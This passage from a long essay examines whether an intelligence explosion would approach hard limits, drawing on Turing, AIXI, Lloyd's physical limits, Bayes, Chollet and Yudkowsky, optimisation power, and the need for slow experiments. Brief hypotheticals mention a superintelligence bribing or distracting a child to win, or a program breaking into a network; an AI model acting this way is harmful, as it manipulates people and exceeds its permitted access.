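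Other questions have answers that no general method can find. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict what the second will do, and then does the opposite. The first program would be wrong about the second, so it cannot exist.

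Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, concludes from this that no test can examine an arbitrary program and always determine whether it is highly intelligent. A machine that searched blindly through all possible programs for a better version of itself would run into this problem.

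But designers write programs for a purpose rather than searching blindly, and they know why they expect a program to work. Programmers also often prove that a particular program will stop. Yampolskiy concedes that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem. Undecidability therefore rules out omniscience, but not machines far more intelligent than any human.

### A most intelligent agent

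Outside games, it is less obvious that there could be a best way to think. On the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed in *Universal Intelligence*, there is one. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that ends at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. One with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

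The highest score belongs to AIXI, a mathematical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future. Hutter notes that, at face value, this maximum makes an intelligence explosion impossible.

Nobody can build AIXI, because some of the programs it has to consider never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm. A computer can only produce a series of estimates that approach AIXI's values, and there is generally no way to tell how close a given estimate is.

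We can also infer very little from a maximum score of 1 about how much room there is below it. Suppose one chess program scores 0.99 and another 0.999, where 1 is perfect play. The difference is tiny on this scale, but Hutter points out that if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − score), they get 100 and 1,000, and perfect play is infinitely far away. He finds the first scale more natural for chess, but accepts that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might determine which of them survives.

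Ord gives the practical example of a system that gets 99% of its tasks right, and so makes a mistake about once in a hundred tasks. At 99.9%, it makes one in a thousand. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even though it has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

The Legg–Hutter score has further problems. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the score depends heavily on the choice of reference computer, which determines which programs count as short. AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if AIXI and the test use the same reference computer. An agent can also do well by memorising what AIXI would do for a limited number of initial steps, if later rewards count for little. On one natural choice of reference computer, an agent that acts at random scores ½, so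 AIXI can score at most twice as much.

The maximum is also an average over all computable environments, whereas people who worry about superintelligence care about only one of them. Bill Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. It would start with no knowledge of roads, and a much less general system with that knowledge would drive better. We can use AIXI to define the highest level of general intelligence precisely, but not to calculate how well a machine could do on Earth.

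### What physics allows

Physics gives figures for this ceiling, at least for computation. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd reviews the known limits and derives some new ones.

The best-known limit is on heat. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is

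1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

The brain's 20 watts would therefore be enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. Hutter cites estimates of the brain's computing capacity ranging from 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit, a machine with the same power supply could perform up to seven million times as many operations as the lower estimate.

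The true gap might be smaller, since an ordinary arithmetic operation on a chip erases many bits. It might also be much larger, because the limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 loses none, since the original value can always be worked out from the result. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers could do every calculation in reversible steps like this, which in principle need not release any heat.

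Energy also limits speed. Quantum mechanics allows a system with average energy E to perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer. Its energy, given by E = mc², is 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. This total is the same for any design, including one that divides the energy among many parts working in parallel, because each part then runs proportionally slower.

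Reaching this figure would mean using the computer's entire mass as energy for calculation, roughly the energy of 21 million tons of TNT, and controlling it completely within one litre. Ordinary computers are nowhere near this, because nearly all their energy remains in the mass of their particles and they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. Lloyd notes, however, that individual operations in laboratory quantum computers already run at the maximum speed possible for their tiny energies.

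Ord's ceiling for a given kind of hardware could be far below all this. Machines that had designed a perfect silicon chip might know of something better but need decades to build the factories for it. His ceiling on resources depends on how much matter the machines can reach. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, but the volume reached by a civilisation spreading outwards at a steady speed grows only with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run.

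### What the extra computation buys

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform about 5 × 10^35 times as many operations per second as the lower estimate for a brain. Whether that is enough depends on the problem.

Suppose a problem has yes-or-no unknowns, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Each extra unknown doubles the number of combinations, so a computer has to be twice as fast to solve the problem in the same time. The limit of physics is about 5 × 10^35 times the speed of the brain, which is about 119 doublings, so a computer at that limit could handle only about 119 more unknowns than the brain in the same time.

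| Computer | Unknowns it can search in a year |
|---|---|
| 10^15 tries a second (rough estimate for a brain) | 74 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 193 |
| The mass of the Earth at Lloyd's limit | 275 |

Using the resources of 200 billion stars instead of one would add another 37 unknowns. A quantum computer could roughly double the number of unknowns by using a search method Lov Grover published in 1996, which needs only about the square root as many steps. Even then, a timetable with a thousand yes-or-no choices would be far out of reach.

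Nobody makes timetables this way. Real problems usually have structure that good algorithms can exploit. Seventy names can be arranged in about 10^100 orders, more than a computer with the mass of the Earth could try in a year at Lloyd's limit. A good sorting method puts them in alphabetical order with fewer than 400 comparisons, because each comparison rules out a vast number of orders at once. A person can do it with index cards in a few minutes. Intelligence is largely the ability to find such shortcuts, so counting operations underestimates what a clever machine could do.

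Some problems seem to have no shortcut that always works. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe that some NP problems are not in P, though nobody has proved it. Yampolskiy concludes that, if they are right, certain classes of problems will only ever be approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

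The second half of this is too strong. A class of problems can count as hard because of its worst cases, even if most of the cases people care about are easy. Better algorithms can also find better approximations on the same hardware. Nobody knows a quick way to find the shortest route through a thousand cities in every case, but existing programs routinely find routes within a few per cent of the shortest.

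However, if a driver's current route is 2% longer than the best one, a superintelligence can save the driver at most 2%. It would have little room for improvement on some problems because they are too hard, and on others because people have already nearly solved them. Problems such as designing proteins or proving theorems lie between these extremes. They may have undiscovered structure that a superintelligence could use, but we can't calculate how much from any physical constant.

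### Thinking faster and thinking better

The limits of physics suggest, at most, that computing could become faster. Hutter argues that a speed explosion, a rapid rise in computing power, is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

He asks us to imagine a virtual world full of simulated people. If engineers make the whole simulation run a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside has slowed down, and none of them becomes more intelligent. If the engineers instead use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, each individual stays the same, although the society as a whole might achieve more.

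If the thinkers sped up but their surroundings did not, they could think longer about each observation and would probably make better decisions. But they would get less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a given amount of information.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a shorter version of the objection, from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that however fast a dog thinks, it will never beat a decent human at chess. This is true because a dog has no method for turning extra time into better moves. But a simple chess program looks further ahead and plays better when given more time, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly. Hutter makes the same point about algorithms in general and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

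The distinction matters for the estimates of software returns, because Hutter thinks a more efficient way of computing the same function may be no more intelligent. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible with fixed computing power, even with better algorithms, but says little about why.

### How much better algorithms could become

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that the ceiling on algorithms is low where it matters most. Nearly every intelligent task involves prediction, so he asks how a system could become better at predicting by changing only itself. He uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

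P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and it lands heads three times. A fair coin does this one time in eight, so the probability that the coin has two heads is 1/(1 + ⅛), or 8/9. No reasoner, however intelligent, can justify any other answer from the same prior and three tosses. To become more certain, it has to toss the coin again.

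Benthall finds four ways a system can improve at prediction. It can calculate the formula more accurately, until the calculation is perfect, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, but Benthall says it has no intelligent way to choose one, since a prior is by definition whatever the system has not learned from data. It can also get better data. He knows of no limit to how much the data could improve, but collecting it depends on the world as well as on the system. He concludes that a system can't improve much by rewriting its own algorithms, though he admits this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

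The argument shows that there is a ceiling, but Benthall treats that ceiling as if it were close. Three hundred yes-or-no unknowns have 2^300 possible combinations. Unless the unknowns have some useful structure, a computer with the mass of the Earth could not update the probability of every combination within a year, even at Lloyd's limit. Real systems have to approximate, and nobody knows how much better their approximations could become. Benthall's claim about priors is true only in a strict sense. A system can use what it learned from earlier tasks as its prior for the next one, and engineers who choose a better structure for a neural network in effect give it a better prior.

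Ord's argument about data is stronger. No method can use a hundred tosses of a roughly fair coin to estimate its bias reliably to much better than five percentage points either way, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many tosses. Ord suggests that the available training data are missing a lot of information, especially about context and things people never put into words. He thinks performance might level off on tasks where a computer can't check the answer, even with unlimited computing power.

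### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet denied that intelligence is something a brain can have more and more of, regardless of its surroundings. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. For example, if all eight sequences of three coin tosses are equally likely, then of the two that start with two heads, one ends with a third head and the other with a tail. The same is true after a thousand heads in a row, so no rule for predicting the next toss can be right more than half the time on average. Chollet inferred that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that every intelligent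 system is specialised for its own problem.

Yudkowsky answers that some sequences are more likely than others in our world. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts heads with probability (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The rule gives 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It learns the bias of any coin, and loses very little if the coin is fair. A person is more general, since a person also notices when heads and tails alternate. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method of prediction that AIXI uses, is the most general of the three and can learn any pattern that a short program produces.

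The no free lunch theorem doesn't set a ceiling on intelligence, because it averages over all possible worlds, almost all of which are pure noise, and a machine only has to perform well in ours. People can solve a much wider range of problems in this world than octopuses can, which is why, as Yudkowsky notes, only people can walk on the Moon.

Chollet also argued that what a brain can achieve depends on the world around it. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language. A brilliant person ten thousand years ago could not have done what a brilliant person does today, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over their circumstances. He concluded that our environment, rather than our brains, now limits what we can do, and that only a whole civilisation could build a superhuman AI.

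Yudkowsky objects that differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all humans have nearly the same brain. If a new mental faculty needed ten genetic parts, and half the population had each of them, only about one person in a thousand would have the complete set. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts, so even geniuses have the same basic faculties as everyone else. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no primate could.

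He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself and within three days was far better than any human. It used none of the knowledge of the game that human players had built up over many generations. This shows that a single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned. However, Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are complete and a computer can generate unlimited data by playing more games. A machine could not learn how a new drug affects people over twenty years by playing against itself.

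Yudkowsky grants that any learner needs some experience, but denies Chollet's claim that it must need a lot. Neither of them shows whether the amount is large or small, and it probably varies from one task to another.

More recent writers have taken up Chollet's doubts about generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether humans are truly general and recommend that AI specialise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single scale of intelligence and expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others. If they are right, there are many ceilings rather than one, and a machine could be close to the best possible performance in mathematics but far from it in other fields.

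Chollet later described intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in a post that the programmer Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where at some point further work hardly matters. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single number but thinks the post is mostly wrong. The example of the two-headed coin supports Chollet to the extent that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from given evidence. But the two sides disagree about how close human or machine intelligence is to the bound now, which the comparison with a ball doesn't show.

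Yudkowsky also accepts that intelligence has limits. He expects even the smartest mind to run out of atoms and usable energy, and to expand no faster than light. But he denies that these limits make such a mind safe, since a supernova is dangerous without being infinitely hot. This is a good defence of the modest claim that the ceiling may be too far above us to make much practical difference. The argument does not require any machine to get near the ceiling.

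### Reasons to stop early

Most of the ceilings so far would stop even a process that went well, but Yampolskiy also collects reasons why it might go badly. A compiler, which translates code into a form that computers can run, can optimise its own code. In his example, the first attempt makes it perhaps 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more rounds it stops improving because it has run out of optimisations it can make. A programmer with a new idea might still make it much faster.

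More intelligent systems might get stuck in a similar way. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that as a system grows more complex, the intelligence it needs to understand itself may grow faster than the intelligence it has. The system would also have to judge whether a successor was better, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. Small, initially harmless errors could build up over many generations until the system broke down.

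His more formal arguments are weaker. In one, he supposes that a program cannot solve some problem. If the program rewrote itself and then solved the problem, he argues, the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along. By this reasoning, people who write a chess program that beats them could already play chess as well as the program.

He takes another argument, about information, from Matt Mahoney. Anyone who has the first program in a chain of self-improving programs can reconstruct the millionth by running the first and counting to a million. The millionth program therefore contains at most about twenty bits of information that were not in the first. But a very short program can be very capable. A few lines of code that search every possible chess game to its end would play perfectly, given enough time. The argument also does not apply to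 a program that learns from the outside world, since such a program takes in new information.

Despite these obstacles, Yampolskiy thinks that we are probably very far below the ultimate limits. He also proposes a convergence theory that comes very close to the near-limit claim. If intelligence has an upper limit, he writes, self-improving systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then shorten their code until they all arrive at the same design, a practical relative of AIXI. He makes exceptions, for example if many equally short programs are equally intelligent, or if the systems are not general. Hutter likewise expects competition to drive a society of machines towards AIXI, as far as their computing power allows.

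Both assume that machines which can improve will keep improving until they are close to the maximum. But competition selects only among existing designs. Yudkowsky notes that evolution had billions of years and never produced an animal with wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads there. Chalmers allows that self-improving machines may also never reach some kinds of mind. If some weakness in the first AI can stop the improvement, two intelligence explosions that began with different systems might end at very different levels, both far below the same physical limit.

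A distant ceiling therefore makes the near-limit claim possible without making it likely. Lloyd likewise warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the limits he describes, "no matter how ingenious computer designers become".

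## What more intelligence can and cannot achieve in the world

The limits on intelligence concern how well a machine could reason or compute. People who expect an intelligence explosion to end in a nearly unlimited optimiser also assume that such a machine could achieve almost any goal. This assumption needs a separate argument, because a machine can find the best possible action and still fail to achieve its goal.

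### Optimisation power in bits

Optimisation power depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good for the agent as the one it got. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this share, s, into a score of

−log₂ s bits.

An agent that hits a target of 1 in 1,024 has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2^10. Opening a safe with a million combinations at the first attempt takes about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the size of the target. A logarithm is convenient because real targets can be extremely small. One in a trillion is only about 40 bits, and Yudkowsky points out that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

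If an agent can reach only a finite number of outcomes, its score has a maximum. In noughts and crosses the maximum is very low. When both players move at random, the second player wins about 29% of games and draws about 13%. Compared with random play, a draw is worth 1.27 bits to the second player and a win 1.80 bits. Against a child who has learned the perfect strategy, a superintelligence can only draw, so it gets 1.27 bits, the same as another such child would. It can get the remaining half a bit only if the child makes a mistake.

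In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky noted that a program could already play draughts provably correctly from the starting position, so no later machine can play that position better. A reader pointed out that skill makes no difference in fair roulette, a little in blackjack and a great deal in chess and Go.

A defender of the near-limit claim can reply that the world allows moves that the rules of a board game don't cover. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a child, for example, might distract the child or bribe it to lose. This is a good reason not to assume that we know every outcome a machine could reach. But a machine can find a clever move only if one exists. Most of Aeschylus's plays are lost, and if no trace of a text survives anywhere, no machine can recover it.

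The score also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. If nine in ten patients would recover from an illness untreated, a doctor whose patient recovers has exerted 0.15 bits of optimisation. If one in 1,024 would recover untreated, the doctor has exerted 10 bits, though the recovery is worth just as much to the patient.

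A large number of bits of optimisation does not prove great power. Anyone can turn a thousand coins heads up in an hour, which takes 1,000 bits if the default is a random toss. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit.

### Intelligence defined as optimisation power

Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as an agent's power to optimise the world according to its preferences across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. Yudkowsky likewise describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

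If we accept this definition, a highly intelligent machine is good at achieving its goals, so anyone who predicts an explosion of intelligence in this sense has to show that machines will become much better at getting results in the world. Most of the evidence for an explosion concerns other things, such as how efficiently companies can train models. Someone who calls a machine more intelligent because it designs better machines, and then concludes that it must be better at getting results in the world, has used "intelligent" in two senses. Chalmers avoided this by distinguishing the capacity that grows from the capacity people care about, and asking for a link between them.

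Suppose intelligence is defined as optimisation power divided by the resources used, and two machines find the same cure for a disease, but one uses a thousandth of the electricity. By this definition it is a thousand times more intelligent, though the patients are no better off. Greater efficiency makes new outcomes possible only where a shortage of resources was preventing them.

Another reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Somebody replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when you buy a phone designed by smart engineers instead of making one yourself. This doesn't explain how a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an obedient army can make extremely unlikely things happen, since the army obeys him because of his position rather than his intelligence.

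Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to separate these factors. He writes an agent's competence as

IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, the range of actions open to the agent. Each runs from 0 to 1. If C is 0, the agent achieves nothing, however intelligent it is. If C is 1 and K is 0.1, raising I from 0 to 1 raises competence only from 1.1 to 1.2. Luuk treats the formula as an accounting device rather than a law. Its main weakness is that it treats the three factors as separate at any given moment, whereas an intelligent agent can use its intelligence to gain more knowledge and control. How quickly it can do so is a question about time, which the formula leaves out.

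### What more computing power has bought

Thorstad's claim that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance relies on data from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Across 31 chess programs from a period in which computing power rose about a hundred-millionfold, ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 extra Elo points. In Go, it was associated with 246. In American government weather forecasts, a tenfold increase reduced the error in temperatures predicted three days ahead by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. In protein folding, it added 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The protein result is the least well supported, because only five systems had usable figures for computing power.

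Ord objects to describing the progress in chess as linear, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, a program that starts level with a fixed opponent improves as follows, with a draw counted as half a win in the last column.

| Computing power | Elo points ahead | Odds in its favour | Expected score in 100 games |
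|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80 |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6 |

All three columns describe the same programs, but the Elo lead rises in a straight line, the odds rise about fourfold each time, and the score soon nears its maximum. Ord thinks overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, since returns may be increasing on one natural scale and diminishing on another, and there is little agreement about which to use.

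The problem is smaller when we know what we want the machine to do. Someone who wants to beat this opponent in a match has no use for the last tenfold increase in the table. Someone planning a harvest cares about degrees and has no reason to convert them to another scale. The error in the three-day forecast fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase, cutting it by another degree would take a thousand times as much computing power. The lines Thompson and colleagues fitted also imply that making a five-day forecast as accurate as a three-day one takes roughly 700 times as much computing power. Ord's reply therefore works for chess and Go, but it doesn't make the gains in weather forecasting any larger.

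These figures are still a poor guide to what greater intelligence could do. Satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same decades as computers, so a correlation with computing power may partly reflect those improvements. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' experiments, such as running a forecast for longer to see whether it improves. They also cite a study that found a modern chess algorithm could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue, which beat him, came later and used far more computing power. If better algorithms can save that much computing, a more intelligent designer might achieve far more than the past trend suggests.

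### Chaos and opponents

More computing power and better algorithms are of limited help in predicting a chaotic system, where tiny errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error in our description of the atmosphere doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. With today's instruments, even a perfect reasoner's forecast would then last only about 20 days. Making the first measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it to about 40 days, and making them a million times more precise would extend it to about 60.

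Forecasters deal with this by running the same model many times from slightly different starting points. Thompson and colleagues report that this can multiply the computation by 50 to 100. Forecasters can then estimate how likely rain is, but they still can't determine which of the possible futures will happen.

However, an agent doesn't always have to predict something to control it. A cyclist can't say in advance how the bicycle will wobble over the next mile, but stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. People put roofs on their houses without knowing when it will rain. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan made months ahead in which every detail has to go right, but much less of one if the machine can observe what is happening and adjust.

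Ord expects similar trouble in predicting other agents. A player who chooses between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a hidden die will on average win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third against any opponent. He also notes that even an optimal reasoner can lose an unbalanced game. For example, a perfect chess player who starts with only a king cannot checkmate anybody.

### Knowledge that only experiments supply

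A machine may also lack knowledge that it cannot get by thinking. If two theories make the same predictions about everything measured so far, a reasoner can prefer the simpler one, but it needs a new measurement to find out which is true. Luuk, who works in pharmaceutical research, gives the example of drug development. Chemists could make about 10^33 drug-like molecules. Making one takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, clinical trials take years, and some effects appear only after decades.

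He argues that intelligence mainly reduces the number of tests that fail. In his model, a researcher has a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would turn out to be useful. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. Luuk uses β as his measure of intelligence. Each pick is then useful with probability β + (1 − β)r, so a researcher with the higher value β₁ finds useful hypotheses faster than one with β₂ by a factor of

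M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r].

Suppose β is 1 for a perfect chooser and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. The perfect chooser is 1.8 times as fast as the researcher if half the hypotheses are useful, and 6.9 times as fast if one in twenty is. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the speed ratio approaches 10, the ratio of the two values of β, but never exceeds it.

Luuk then simulated researchers who start with a tenth of the relevant knowledge and have to find the rest among many useless hypotheses. They can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital domain and 100 units in the physical domain. The table gives the average time each researcher took to make all the gains available to it.

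| Researcher | Digital domain | Physical domain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost random (β = 0.0009) | 814 | 80,626 |
| Ordinary (β = 0.1) | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser (β = 1) | 9.4 | 902 |

A researcher who chooses tests almost at random in the digital domain finishes sooner than one who chooses perfectly in the physical domain. The perfect chooser needs about nine tests in either domain, so nearly all of the difference between its digital time of 9.4 and its physical time of 902 comes from the assumption that physical tests take a hundred times as long.

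The simulations also illustrate a dilemma for people who expect intelligence to bring very fast progress, because a superintelligence can have a large advantage over people and still progress slowly. In an easier case with no useless hypotheses added to the pool, the superintelligent researcher took 12.2 units and the ordinary one 22.0. When Luuk added three useless hypotheses for every real one, they took 13.1 and 97.8. The advantage of superintelligence rose from 1.8-fold to 7.5-fold, but only because the ordinary researcher slowed so much.

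The tenfold limit is uncertain because it assumes a β of 0.1 for the ordinary researcher, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If their β were 0.001 on a problem where one hypothesis in a million is useful, the same formula would allow a perfect chooser to be almost a thousand times as fast.

The model's main weakness is that intelligence only affects which hypotheses are tested, never how long a test takes. Suppose a project needs nine consecutive tests of 100 days each, or 900 days in total. If the first test establishes a new method that takes only 10 days, the whole project takes 180 days. Luuk replies that researchers also have to test a new method at the old speed, but this applies only to the first test. He acknowledges that his simulation doesn't capture this possibility and calls the fixed test time its strongest structural commitment.

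A good experimenter can also learn more from each test. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but ten tests are enough if the laboratory mixes the samples. It labels them with the ten-digit binary numbers from 0 to 1,023. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The positive results show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, and the rest are 0. The laboratory can run all ten tests at the same time. In Luuk's model, each test concerns a single hypothesis, and the researcher runs the tests one by one.

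Some delays would remain however clever the experimenter was. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. A superintelligence might have designed a suitable particle accelerator much sooner, but somebody would still have had to build it. Luuk reports that Bostrom expects a superintelligence to infer a great deal from very little evidence. This is plausible where existing data contain an answer that nobody has noticed. But such inference cannot reveal a side effect that appears only after ten years, unless an earlier measurable sign indicates it.

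### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics and programming avoid most of these delays. A computer can check each step of a formal proof or run a program's tests. If each check takes a second, a machine can try a million ideas in less than twelve days, whereas at a month per check, trying them one after another would take more than 80,000 years. When checks are fast, a machine can succeed without being good at guessing which idea will work.

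Easy checks also help to train AI models. Ord notes that much of the recent progress in AI has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer marks the model's answers automatically and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely.

Results reported in 2026 fit this pattern. They include the AI companies' tests on optimisation problems and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord reports that this horizon has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, for routine professional work on a computer. METR says it can't estimate horizons longer than 16 hours with its tasks, because none of them is longer than that.

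Even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Ord points out that the model might still be unable to keep learning after training, or to learn from a few examples. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computing power. Software tests have a similar weakness. They can quickly show that an accounting program adds up correctly, but it takes five years to find out whether a company is still glad it bought the program after that long.

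Luuk observes that a theorem gives nobody control over the physical world until somebody builds something that uses it. A program, by contrast, can act as soon as it works, for example by moving money or breaking into a network. He accepts that intelligence could produce results very quickly where everything that matters is digital. The case for such speed is much weaker for a new vaccine, because a machine might design one in an afternoon, but testing whom it protects would still take months.

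### Intelligence and accumulated technique

People also get results by using techniques that others worked out. A physics student today can solve problems that Archimedes could not. Measuring intelligence only by results would therefore rank the student higher, though few people would call the student more intelligent. Luuk avoids this problem by comparing systems that have the same knowledge and computing budget. The more intelligent system is the one whose proposals pass the test more often.

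Luuk uses Archimedes to argue that intelligence cannot replace missing knowledge. Archimedes had no algebraic notation or calculus. He also lacked Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which tested whether the Earth's motion affects the measured speed of light. Luuk thinks Archimedes could not conceivably have arrived at relativity in one lifetime, and that a superintelligence would face the same kind of barrier.

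The example supports only part of this conclusion. Mathematicians developed algebraic notation and calculus mainly by thinking, and an Archimedes who thought a thousand times faster might have invented both in his lifetime. But Brahe had to look at the sky, and Michelson and Morley had to build their apparatus. The barrier is therefore much lower for knowledge that needs no new observations.

A machine built today would also start with almost everything people have written down, but it would lack what they never wrote down, such as a technician's feel for when a delicate instrument is about to go wrong. Luuk adds that published knowledge may be unreliable or leave out essential details, so a machine might have to repeat some of the work to learn which parts to trust.

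Tools and methods can also keep improving when intelligence does not. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains. If machine intelligence levelled off modestly above ours, machines could still accumulate better instruments and methods for centuries, and might eventually do things that now seem impossible. Once their intelligence stopped growing, though, their progress would depend on how quickly they could build things and try them out.

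## Why people find the argument convincing

Most people who believe in an intelligence explosion have probably never estimated a returns ratio or solved a growth equation. They read a short argument that seemed obviously right. Some of the features that make it convincing are good evidence for it, but others would make a false argument just as convincing.

### A short argument that looks like a proof

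Good's passage is short enough that people often quote it in full. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) opens a journal issue of replies to Chalmers with it. A reader can keep the whole argument in mind, and each sentence seems to follow from the one before. The premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity looks the safest, since it is nearly true by definition.

Good's argument gives us good reason to expect a machine that designs better than any person. But an intelligence explosion also depends on assumptions he left out, about how large the gains are, how long they take and where they stop. A reader who checks only what he wrote will not notice these assumptions.

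The word "design" is also ambiguous. It can mean working out a plan for a machine, which is certainly an intellectual activity, though the plan may not work. It can also mean arriving at a plan that works, which usually includes building prototypes and running experiments, and these take more than intellect. The premise is nearly true by definition only in the first sense, but an explosion requires designs that work.

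### Small steps and familiar explosions

Someone who doubts that a machine could ever be a thousand times more intelligent than Einstein may readily agree that a machine could design a slightly better machine, which could then design another slightly better one. No single step seems worth disputing, but together the steps lead to the claim the person doubted.

The argument can seem convincing because each improvement it describes is only a small step beyond the last. But small steps lead to a vast total only if whatever makes the first step possible also makes the later ones possible. According to an old story, the Greek wrestler Milo of Croton lifted a calf every day from its birth until it was a full-grown bull. It is hard to say on which day he should have failed, since the animal was never much heavier than the day before, yet nobody thinks he could have done the same with a baby elephant.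 A savings account can keep growing because the bank pays the same rate on a large balance as on a small one. Whether machine design can keep improving in a similar way depends on the returns to each improvement, which we can't work out from the size of the steps.

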